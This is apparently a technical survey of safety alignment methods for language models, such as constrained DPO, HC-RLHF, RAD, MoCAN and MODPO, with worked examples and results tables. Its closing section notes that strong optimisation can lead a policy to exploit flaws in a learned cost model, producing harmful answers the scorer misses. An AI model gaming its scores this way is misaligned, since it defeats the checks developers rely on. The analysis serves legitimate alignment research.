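A model can also meet a limit on average cost while often producing harmful responses. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to keep its average cost at or below 0. The model met the limit with an average of −0.58, but its costs had a spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs were roughly bell-shaped, almost half the responses were unsafe by the cost model's standard.

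Training alone can't enforce a strict harm limit on every response, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. Training can only make harmful responses rare. Pandit and colleagues also warn that training against the worst response would be brittle, and they limit average harm instead.

A developer could compromise by limiting how often responses fall below the threshold, but this wouldn't limit how harmful those responses could be. Suppose up to 5% of responses may score below 7 for harmlessness. The most helpful policy would give the hedged answer 95% of the time and the full answer, which scores 0 for harmlessness, the other 5%. It would average 3.35 for helpfulness, compared with 3.25 if it replaced the full answer with the much safer partial answer.

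### A statistical test of the average

Even a policy that seems to meet an average limit may have done so by luck, because training estimates the average from a limited number of responses. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, called HC-RLHF, addresses this with a test on prompts that the developer keeps out of training. The trained model answers $m$ such prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If $\bar c$ is their average cost and $s$ their standard deviation, the test calculates an upper bound on the true average:

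$$U = \bar c + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, and $\delta$ is the risk of error that the developer accepts. If $U$ is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the original model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and a $\delta$ of 10%, the margin is about 0.2, so a model needs an average cost of −0.2 or lower to pass a limit of 0. To make passing likely, training adds an enlarged version of this margin to the average cost and aims to keep the sum within the limit.

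The researchers prove that the algorithm has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model that exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples unless a few extreme values dominate the average. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, so the guarantee does not cover attackers who reword requests to get past the model's training.

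A model just over the limit passes the test about one time in ten. If a developer trained ten such models and tested each on fresh prompts, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one passed. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 90% chance of being within the limit.

The researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with a limit of 0 and a $\delta$ of 10%, and it never returned a model over the limit. Thirty successes are barely enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. This is unsurprising because HC-RLHF aims below the limit.

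On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF version of the Llama model more helpful than the Safe RLHF version in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It rated the HC-RLHF version less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%. If both models were on the attainable front, a stricter limit should reduce helpfulness somewhat, so by GPT-4's judgment at least one of them was probably below the front.

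A more basic problem in these experiments is that the cost model's scale has no fixed zero, because the researchers dropped the safety-label term from Safe RLHF's loss. So even if the test shows with high confidence that the average cost is below 0, the average response may not be safe.

### Limits on the whole distribution of harm

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares entire cost distributions instead of average costs. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of a policy's responses do not exceed, so that only the worst 5% of responses have a cost above $Q_\pi(0.95)$. A policy is safer than the reference in the strongest sense if $Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$. Under this condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, the trained policy is no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given level of harm.

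Many pairs of distributions cross, so neither dominates the other. The method, called RAD, therefore requires a minimum total improvement $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big\}\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights count all responses alike. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) puts all the weight on the worst responses, such as the most harmful 5%. Other schemes raise the weight gradually towards the harmful end. The two policies in the earlier example both have an average cost of −3, but the worst 1% of responses average −3 for one and +96 for the other, so CVaR distinguishes them.

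The formula counts only improvements, not the places where the trained policy is worse. With equal weights, a policy could meet the requirement by making ordinary responses much safer even if its worst responses became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted harm falls by at least $\kappa$ minus any such worsening. They expect the worsening to approach zero as training converges, but the constraint does not enforce this.

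They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails with three seeds per method. RAD had to improve on the reference by 10 points, and Safe RLHF had a limit of −10 on its average. The two limits are comparable because the reference averaged about 0. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model scored as safe, then how GPT-4o-mini judged responses against Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

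| Weights in RAD | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Worst responses only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising by a power rule | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF reached 93% safe responses. RAD with equal weights was no better, so the gains seem to come from emphasizing the worst responses. The two schemes with rising weights won 8 to 10 percentage points more comparisons than they lost, and the reward model rated them about as helpful as Safe RLHF. CVaR's 4-point lead is smaller than the variation between seeds. It also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and won fewer helpfulness comparisons, as one would expect from a method that targets only the worst responses.

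RAD's cost model, like HC-RLHF's, learned only from comparisons, so the percentages of safe responses depend on an arbitrary cutoff between safe and unsafe. The HarmBench comparisons avoid this problem, and they are modest evidence that weighting the worst responses more heavily can reduce harm on unfamiliar prompts. However, they don't measure how often severe harm occurs, and concern about severe harm is the main reason for not relying on the average.

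### Caps where a score stops being reliable

A limit can also protect against errors in the scores. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) sets a target for each reward at its "proxy point", the level beyond which raising the reward makes the responses worse.

"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" studied GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations in which the model writes the next line. One reward measured how closely the words matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of other measures of language quality and diversity stood in for human judgment. Training on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, made this evaluation score rise at first and then fall. The reward value at which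 the score peaked is called the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, training on one also changed the other, so the best combination of the two differed from the pair of proxy points found separately.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried several ways to use the proxy points. One method maximises a weighted sum of the rewards while keeping each reward from exceeding its proxy point. Another keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to hit its target exactly. In this method, a reward's Lagrange multiplier can become negative, which pushes the reward back down when it overshoots. They report that constrained training improved the evaluation score. They also developed a way to search for the proxy points in a single run, instead of training several models first.

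The same idea could help with harm scores. If, in Safe RLHF's comparison, the models with a high fixed weight on harm were over-optimising their cost scores, a floor on those scores would have prevented it and left more room for helpfulness. To set the floor, the developer would need a trusted measure of harm to compare with the cost model, and the right floor may differ between runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model based on a language model, repeating the search several times and using the most conservative proxy point.

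### Calculating λ before training

With an average limit and a KL penalty, the developer can calculate λ without training a policy at all. Let $\tau$ be the limit on average cost. For a fixed λ, the policy maximises the average of $r - \lambda(c - \tau)$ minus the KL penalty. The identity used earlier for weighted sums gives the highest value any policy can reach on one prompt, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the normaliser. Averaging over prompts gives

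$$g(\lambda) = \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - \tau)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right]$$

This is the dual function. The right λ is the non-negative value that minimizes $g$. The trained policy no longer appears in the formula, so the developer can find λ using only responses from the reference policy and their scores.

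The function $g$ is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a false minimum. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which uses the same formula to steer a model while it generates text, shows that the slope of $g$ is $\tau$ minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. The slope is negative when the policy is too harmful, so λ has to rise, and positive when the average cost is below $\tau$, so λ has to fall. A developer can therefore find λ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

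In the four-answer example, take $\beta = 1$, a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, and a minimum average harmlessness of 7. Harmlessness is the negative of cost, so the function becomes

$$g(\lambda) = \log\frac{e^{10-7\lambda} + e^{8-\lambda} + e^{3+\lambda} + e^{3\lambda}}{4}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the best policy averages 6.06 for harmlessness, which is too low, and at $\lambda = 2$ it averages 8.00, which is higher than needed. A $\lambda$ of 1.5 gives 6.63 and 1.75 gives 7.20, and halving the interval further leads to about 1.67. The resulting policy gives the partial answer 68% of the time, the refusal 18%, the hedged answer 13% and the full answer almost never. It averages 5.9 for helpfulness. Safe RLHF had a lower $\lambda$ in the same example, about 1.4, because it divides its scores by $1 + \lambda$, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger.

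Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turned this calculation into a training method called MoCAN. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference policy and scored them once. The same scores can be reused to find λ for any limit or KL coefficient. They then labelled pairs of responses by their combined scores at the chosen λ and trained the model once with DPO.

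They define the limit as a minimum improvement in safety over the reference policy instead of a fixed threshold. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores shifts both policies' averages equally, so the improvement stays the same. The same constant can change whether a policy meets HC-RLHF's fixed threshold.

A second version, PECAN, needs no separate reward or cost model. It trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety, both with DPO. To score a response for helpfulness or safety, it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability for that response from the corresponding model's.

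The calculation works only if the samples include the responses that the trained policy should give. Suppose the reference policy gives a good partial answer once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 128 responses has about a 1.3% chance of containing one, so λ for such prompts will usually be estimated without one. A small $\beta$ makes this worse, because a few high-scoring samples then dominate the average.

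Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on Alpaca-7B with the public Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They set eight safety requirements, ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.4, and predicted the safety improvement for each from the reference samples. After training, the measured improvements were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met the requirements. The predictions and measurements used the same cost model, so the experiment tests the calculation of λ and the DPO training, but not whether the responses became safer by any other measure.

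In a separate check, GPT-4-turbo compared the trained models with Alpaca-7B. MoCAN's models formed the best trade-off curve among the methods tested, which included Beaver-v1, the first-round Safe RLHF model. MoCAN calculates λ before training and then keeps it fixed, so this result weakens the case that λ has to change during training, although the switch from PPO to DPO may also have helped.

Huang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the learned scores cause correspondingly small losses in helpfulness and safety. But they measure these errors on responses from the reference policy, and training may move the policy towards responses where the errors are larger. The proof also requires that the true best policy still meets the limit when the learned cost model is used to measure harm. Du and colleagues object that this is hard to verify.

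### Constrained forms of DPO

The constrained versions of DPO differ mainly in how they combine the separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and in where λ comes from.

Liu and colleagues' constrained DPO uses a reward model $r$ and a cost model $c$ to relabel the pairs. For the current λ, it scores each response by $r - \lambda c$, draws new preference labels from a Bradley-Terry model of those scores and trains with DPO. It then estimates the new policy's average cost and raises or lowers λ. Liu and colleagues prove that each DPO run leads to the optimal policy for its λ if the relabeled dataset is large enough and the model fits it perfectly. Unlike the dual calculation, constrained DPO needs another DPO run every time λ changes.

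Their evaluation used five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method is more helpful than Safe RLHF under the same limit of 0. But Beaver-v1's cost was far below that limit, and neither constrained DPO model dominates it, since both have higher costs. Beaver-v1 also started from a different model, Alpaca-7B. The table shows that Beaver-v1 could have been more helpful and still met the limit, but not that constrained DPO reaches a better front.

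Wachi and colleagues' SACPO (2024) avoids relabelling by training for one goal after the other. It relies on a property of the best policy for a given λ:

$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_r\, e^{-\lambda c/\beta}, \qquad \pi_r \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the best policy for helpfulness alone. A developer can train $\pi_r$ with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, then use it as the reference policy for a second DPO run on the harmlessness comparisons, with a KL coefficient of $\beta/\lambda$. In theory, this gives the same policy as training on both goals at once.

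The second step may have to undo much of the first. In the four-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the helpful-only policy refuses about once in 25,000 attempts, and the final policy refuses 18% of the time. Small errors in how the first model handles refusals could therefore have large effects on the final model.

Because SACPO relies on a preset λ, its theoretical guarantee includes a term for the gap between that λ and the right one, and according to Du and colleagues nothing bounds that term. Their own method, primal-dual DPO, keeps the helpful-only model but learns λ. Rearranging the formula above expresses the cost of a response through the two policies:

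$$c(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The more harmful a response is, the further its probability under the final policy should fall below its probability under the helpful-only model. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss for the harm comparisons gives a loss on the policy itself, as in ordinary DPO. For a fixed λ, this is mathematically the same as SACPO's second step, so the main addition is adjusting λ repeatedly.

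Du and colleagues train two models, whereas Safe RLHF and constrained DPO require three (reward, cost and policy). Assuming that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards and costs are bounded, they prove bounds on how much helpfulness is lost and how far the harm limit is exceeded. These bounds depend on how well the preference data cover the relevant responses. A second version of the method removes this dependence by collecting new comparisons during training and seeking out unfamiliar responses.

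SafeDPO (2025) is simpler still, because it trains only one model and has no λ. As Du and colleagues describe it, SafeDPO swaps the labels of a pair when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs DPO. If an answer counts as safe when its harmlessness is at least 7, the new order of the four answers is hedged, refusal, full, partial. The most helpful safe answer comes first, as it would under a per-response limit. But the full answer still ranks above the much less harmful partial one, because both are unsafe and SafeDPO swaps only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. In their experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, Du and colleagues found that primal-dual DPO performed significantly better than SafeDPO.

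### A penalty that never changes

Pandit and colleagues remove the search for λ in a different way. They maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\{J_C(\pi),\, 0\}$$

where $J_R$ is average helpfulness, $J_C$ is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, and λ is fixed.

The cutoff at the limit makes λ much easier to choose, because the developer only has to set it high enough. In the four-answer example without a KL penalty, a weighted sum switches from always giving partial answers to always refusing at λ = 2. With the cutoff, every λ above 2 gives the right mixture, because raising harmlessness to 7 improves the objective despite the loss of helpfulness, and raising it further adds no benefit.

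Pandit and colleagues prove a version of this. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ for a given tolerance $\epsilon$, the best policy for that $\lambda$ is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, and it exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. The constant seems too small by a factor of two when rewards can be negative, since two policies' average rewards can then differ by $2R_{\max}$. This matters little in practice because they use a moderate fixed $\lambda$ instead of calculating it from the formula.

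The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. During training, the penalty applies at full strength when the estimated average cost is above the limit and disappears when it is below. With a λ of 5 in the example, the penalty would have to be active about 40% of the time to match the correct weight of 2. The effective weight therefore still varies during training, even though λ is fixed. A large λ also makes each switch more abrupt, which could make training unstable.

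Pandit and colleagues' safety classifier may explain some of their method's results. It is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with its last six layers fine-tuned, and it agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time.

### What the guarantees cover

All of these guarantees apply to learned scores or the preference labels behind them, not to harm itself. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation can lead a policy to systematically exploit small flaws in a score once its responses fall outside the range where the score is accurate. Constrained training rewards helpful responses with low cost scores, including harmful answers that the cost model fails to recognise as harmful. HC-RLHF's test on new prompts would miss these answers because the same cost model scores them.

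Even a cost model that predicted its labels perfectly would repeat their faults. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) distinguishes errors in predicting labels from the mismatch between labels and what people intend. Harm labels also depend on the rules annotators follow. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's purpose. Even a partial answer to the firework question might count as unsafe under that rule, while OpenAI's safe-completion training would encourage such an answer. A model held to the same numerical limit could therefore behave quite differently depending on which rule is used.

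Developers could avoid relying on the cost model in the final test by having people label the held-out responses. If annotators found no harmful responses among 4,000, developers could be 95% confident that annotators would label less than about 0.075% of the model's responses to prompts of that kind as harmful.

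## Training a set of models along the front

A limit on harm suits a developer who already knows how much harm is acceptable. Other developers want to compare several trade-offs before choosing one, or to give different models to different users, so they need a set of models spread along the front. The simplest way to get one is a sweep, which trains a separate model for each weighting of helpfulness against harmlessness. Researchers have tried to reduce the computing time of each run, bring each model closer to the front, and choose more carefully which models to train. These changes are useful only if they give better results than a simple sweep with the same total computing time.

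### Cheaper runs for each weight

Zhou and colleagues took reinforcement learning out of the sweep. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), needs comparisons for one goal and a reward model for the other. Suppose the comparisons are for helpfulness and the reward model $r_S$ scores harmlessness. As in DPO, the derivation starts from the best policy for a given weight $w$ and solves for the reward, which is now the weighted sum:

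$$w\,r_H + (1-w)\,r_S = \beta \log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z_w(x)$$

Moving $r_S$ to the other side and dividing by $w$ gives the helpfulness reward alone:

$$r_H = \frac{1}{w}\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z_w(x) - (1-w)\,r_S\Big)$$

The annotators compared the responses only for helpfulness, so this is the reward that goes into the Bradley-Terry model. The normaliser cancels, as it does in DPO. Let $y^+$ be the response that annotators found more helpful, $y^-$ the other, and $h_\theta$ the rise in a response's log-probability above the reference. The loss is then

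$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w}\big[\beta\,(h_\theta(y^+) - h_\theta(y^-)) - (1-w)\,(r_S(y^+) - r_S(y^-))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The harmlessness term is called the margin. When $w = 1$, it disappears and leaves ordinary DPO. When $w = 0$, the formula would divide by zero, so Zhou and colleagues label the pairs at random and the policy learns only from the margin.

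In the four-answer example, the partial answer scores 8 points higher than the refusal on helpfulness and 4 points lower on harmlessness. With $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the margin makes the loss lowest when $h_\theta$ is higher for the partial answer by $0.5 \times 8 - 0.5 \times 4 = 2$. Its odds against the refusal therefore grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, the same factor as under RLHF with the weighted reward.

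A simpler alternative is to run DPO on both sets of comparisons at once and weight the two losses, but this has a different optimum. In the example, annotators would choose the partial answer 99.97% of the time for helpfulness and the refusal 98.2% of the time for harmlessness. With equal weights, the combined loss fits the average of these choices, so the two answers end up with almost even odds. The helpfulness gap is twice as large as the harmlessness gap, but this has little effect on the result.

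Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weights on their relabelled BeaverTails examples and scored them with the same reward models that had labelled the examples. MODPO produced a better front than the weighted DPO loss, which they attribute partly to the noise of learning both goals together. Compared with RLHF on the weighted reward, MODPO was generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. They suggest that refusing is easy to learn through reinforcement learning, which would explain RLHF's small advantage on harmlessness. When they used the original human labels, with GPT models as judges, MODPO's front was only marginally better than RLHF's.

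The saving in computing time is much clearer. Training one safety model took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF, so a six-model sweep would take about 24 GPU-hours instead of 83. These figures exclude the time spent training reward models, but a developer trains those only once for the whole sweep, and MODPO needs one fewer than RLHF.

ParetoHqD, the method by Gu and colleagues that selects example responses near the front, also avoids reinforcement learning. For each preference direction, it fine-tunes the model in two stages, each on its own small set of selected examples. This is simple and takes little compute, but the model learns by imitating the examples, so their quality limits how good its trade-off can be.

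### When the gradients conflict

Another group of methods changes the direction of each training step. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are $g_H = (3, 1)$ for the helpfulness loss and $g_S = (-1, 1)$ for the harmlessness loss. Their dot product is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -2$. A negative dot product means that the gradients conflict, so a small step against either gradient lowers that loss but raises the other.

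With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the combined gradient is $0.8\,g_H + 0.2\,g_S = (2.2, 1)$. A step against it lowers the helpfulness loss by 7.6 and raises the harmlessness loss by 1.2 per unit of step size. A step in the direction $(0, -1)$ would lower both losses by 1 per unit. Such a common descent direction often exists even when the gradients conflict, but a step against the weighted gradient may not lower both losses.

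Multiple gradient descent finds a common descent direction by choosing the mixture of gradients with the shortest length. In the example this is $\tfrac14 g_H + \tfrac34 g_S = (0, 1)$. The method avoids steps that worsen either goal, but it does not use the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that the developer wanted. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), or GAPO, applies this method to language models and rescales the gradients to balance the goals. He and Maghsudi's PAMA needs less computation because it finds the mixture by solving a small problem whose size depends on the number of goals, which avoids a calculation over billions of parameters.

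RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains on one DPO loss per goal and builds on an earlier technique called conflict-averse gradient descent. It starts from the gradient $g_0$ given by the developer's weights and searches within a distance of $c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert$ from it for the step that most improves whichever goal would improve least. In the example with $c = 0.4$, the step is opposite to $(1.52, 1.68)$ instead of $(2.2, 1)$. It lowers the helpfulness loss by 6.2 and the harmlessness loss by 0.17, giving up a little progress on helpfulness to stop harmlessness from getting worse.

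The correction added to $g_0$ is a mixture of the two gradients, and Chen and colleagues found that it could heavily favour the goal the developer cared about less. RACO therefore caps each goal's weight in the correction at the developer's weight for that goal. If the mixture is 0.3 helpfulness and 0.7 harmlessness and the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the cap changes the mixture to 0.3 and 0.2, which reduces harmlessness's share from 70% to 40%. The method then rescales the correction to a fixed length, so the cap has no effect when the correction consists of a single gradient, as in the two-parameter example.

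**Pareto-critical points.** These methods stop at Pareto-critical points, another name for the Pareto stationary points that PAMA reaches, where no small step improves every goal. At such a point, some mixture of the gradients is zero:

$$\lambda\, g_H + (1-\lambda)\, g_S = 0 \quad \text{for some } \lambda \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Such a point need not lie on the front, because a much better model may exist more than a small step away. The condition also holds whenever one gradient is zero. If a model refuses so consistently that its harmlessness loss is flat, it is Pareto-critical even if it could become more helpful without becoming less harmless.

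Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to Pareto-critical points that are also stationary points of the ordinary weighted loss. Plain training on the weighted DPO loss could therefore stop at the same points. RACO may converge faster or reach a better point, but the theorem does not imply that it can reach trade-offs that are unreachable with the weighted loss. Like the weighted loss, RACO also tends to average annotators' choices instead of their scores.

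To test RACO on safety, Chen and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each with about 4 billion parameters, on BeaverTails. They used helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, and compared RACO with the weighted DPO loss and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. RACO had the best overall trade-off on all four models, as scored by the BeaverTails reward models. On the base Qwen3 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3, it was the only method that consistently improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO scored slightly lower than the alternatives on harmlessness and much higher on helpfulness.

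Direct comparisons by GPT-5.1, which was instructed to put harmlessness first, gave weaker support. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the alternative and the model. With equal weights the range was 47% to 71%, and with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 some win rates fell to around 45%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each is based on about 166 judgments. With so few judgments, chance alone could explain any win rate between roughly 42% and 58%, a range that includes half of the win rates at weights of 0.5 and 0.8.

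The gain from a gradient method depends on the data. When two labels rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders, the two DPO losses have gradients that point in exactly opposite directions on that pair, so no step can improve both. In Chen and colleagues' other experiment, on summaries that should be both good and short, 60% of the pairs had conflicting labels. Both losses can improve together only through the remaining pairs and through the parameters that prompts share.

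### Accepting temporary losses

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that common descent is too restrictive. A model may need to get worse on one goal for a while to reach a region where it can do better on both, and a method that forbids losses will never get it there. Their alternative, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), reduces the penalty for a loss on one goal when the model improves on the others.

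PLC works within PPO, where each token has an advantage $A_k$ for each goal $k$, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected. If a token's advantage is negative on one goal and the combined advantage $S$ of the others is positive, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by

$$m = 2\,\sigma(-S/\tau)$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly leniency grows. Suppose a token gains 0.1 on helpfulness and loses 0.3 on harmlessness. With equal weights, an ordinary weighted sum gives it −0.1, and training makes it less likely. With $\tau = 0.05$, PLC counts only 24% of the loss, and the total becomes slightly positive. With only two goals, the developer's weights cancel out of $S$, so a developer who puts 0.9 on harmlessness gets the same discount as one who puts 0.1 on it.

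This leniency could favour extreme answers. In the four-answer example, suppose a policy averages 6.7 for helpfulness and 6.1 for harmlessness, and the discount removes losses completely. With equal weights, the refusal then gets +1.95, the full answer +1.65, the hedged answer +0.95 and the partial answer +0.65. Training would move away from the partial answer, even though it has the highest weighted score. Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency fades as training converges, but acknowledge that the advantages must first become less variable, which may take a long time.

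Their experiments did not show this failure. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF with equal weights and had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate the responses:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| Better of two single-goal models | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |

GAPO's average was no better than that of a model trained for one goal, which is a poor result for multiple gradient descent. PLC with the leniency switched off is the most relevant test of a plain sweep, because it is close to RLHF on a weighted sum. It levelled off at clearly lower rewards than full PLC.

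The gain may depend on luck or careful tuning. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the two rewards added up to 2.68 at a temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. A real effect of temperature would probably be smoother, so differences between training runs may be as large as some of the differences between methods.

### Optimising the set as a whole

All the methods described so far train each model separately. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) introduces HaM, which trains several policies together to maximise their joint hypervolume. The developer does not have to choose weights, and a policy adds to the hypervolume only where it covers a region that the others do not.

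The developer still has to choose a reference point for measuring the dominated area, and this choice takes over part of the weights' role. In the four-answer example with a reference point of (0, 0), a policy that always gives the partial answer covers an area of 48. Adding the hedged answer contributes 6 more, while the full answer and the refusal contribute nothing because each scores 0 on one goal. With a reference point of (−5, −5), the refusal would contribute 20, the hedged answer 16 and the full answer 10.

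Evolutionary search does not use gradients. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) keeps a population of 32 adapters, small sets of added parameters that change the behaviour of a fixed model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. In each of 50 generations, it scores every adapter for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Adapters are more likely to become parents if few others dominate them and they lie in sparsely populated parts of the front. It makes new adapters by adding random noise to a parent and sometimes averaging it with an adapter from an archive.

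The archive divides the three scores into a grid of 1,000 cells and keeps the best adapter found in each. Usually 100 to 300 cells are filled, so the developer can choose among many trade-offs. But each generation uses a new sample of 256 prompts. If archived adapters keep their original scores, an adapter tested on an easy sample may keep its cell even after a better one is found.

Guo and colleagues gave every method 48 GPU-hours. EvoPref covered 82.5% of preference categories, compared with 70.0% for ORPO, a relative of DPO, with about the same overall quality on RewardBench (75.5% and 75.0%). The equal budget is a strength of the comparison, but a population of models should cover more preferences than one model trained on one loss. The comparison did not include a gradient-based method that trains a set of models by sweeping the weights. MODPO, at four GPU-hours per model, could have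 trained about 12 models of the size it used within the same budget.

### Choosing which weights to train

A developer can also keep ordinary training and choose the weights better. PALM, by Kim and colleagues, is a method for finding a small set of models that contains a near-optimal one for every weight. A small set can be enough because a model trained for one weight does almost as well at nearby weights as models trained for them, as in the earlier example of a sweep in steps of 0.1.

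**The grid.** PALM starts from a list of candidate weight pairs that is denser near the extremes. In each pair, it sets the larger weight to 1 and the smaller one to either 0 or a value from a series that grows by a constant factor from a minimum $\alpha$ to 1. It then rescales the pair to sum to 1. With a minimum of 1/32 and doubling at each step, the smaller weight can be 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.11, 0.20, 0.33 or 0.50. Either objective can have the smaller weight, so there are 13 candidates, counting the equal pair once.

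PALM uses a lazy search, which trains models at only some of the candidate weights. The best achievable score is a convex function of the weight, so between two trained weights it cannot rise above the straight line joining their scores. This line is an upper bound, and the best score among the existing models is a lower bound. If the two bounds are close enough, PALM trains no more models between those weights. Otherwise it trains one at the weight where the gap is largest.

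In the four-answer example without a KL penalty, training at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ produces the refusal and the full answer, each with a weighted score of 10. At $w = 0.5$ the ceiling is 10 and the floor is 5, so PALM trains there and gets the partial answer, with a score of 7. The largest remaining gap between ceiling and floor is 1.33, at $w = 1/3$, so with a tolerance of 1.5 points the search ends after three models. In practice, a failed training run lowers the ceiling as well as the floor, so the search can stop too early. After the search, PALM prunes models that the others make redundant.

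**The size bound.** For $d$ goals, PALM returns at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

models. With no KL penalty, the best of them falls short of the optimum at any weight by at most a fraction $2\mu$, plus $3d\alpha$ times the largest total reward. The bound grows slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks but quickly with the number of goals. It is far too loose to plan with. For two goals, $\mu = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ would guarantee a loss of at most 10% plus 6% of the largest total reward, and the bound would allow 1,109 models.

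Kim and colleagues needed only very small sets of models. In their safety experiment, they combined two specialised versions of Alpaca-7B while generating text, so they had to evaluate each weight but did no new training for it. The table gives the largest loss in weighted score among 100 random test weights, relative to a model made for that exact weight.

| Models kept | Weights PALM tried | PALM | Evenly spaced weights |
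|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 44.5% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 7 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 5 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.04% | 1.0% |

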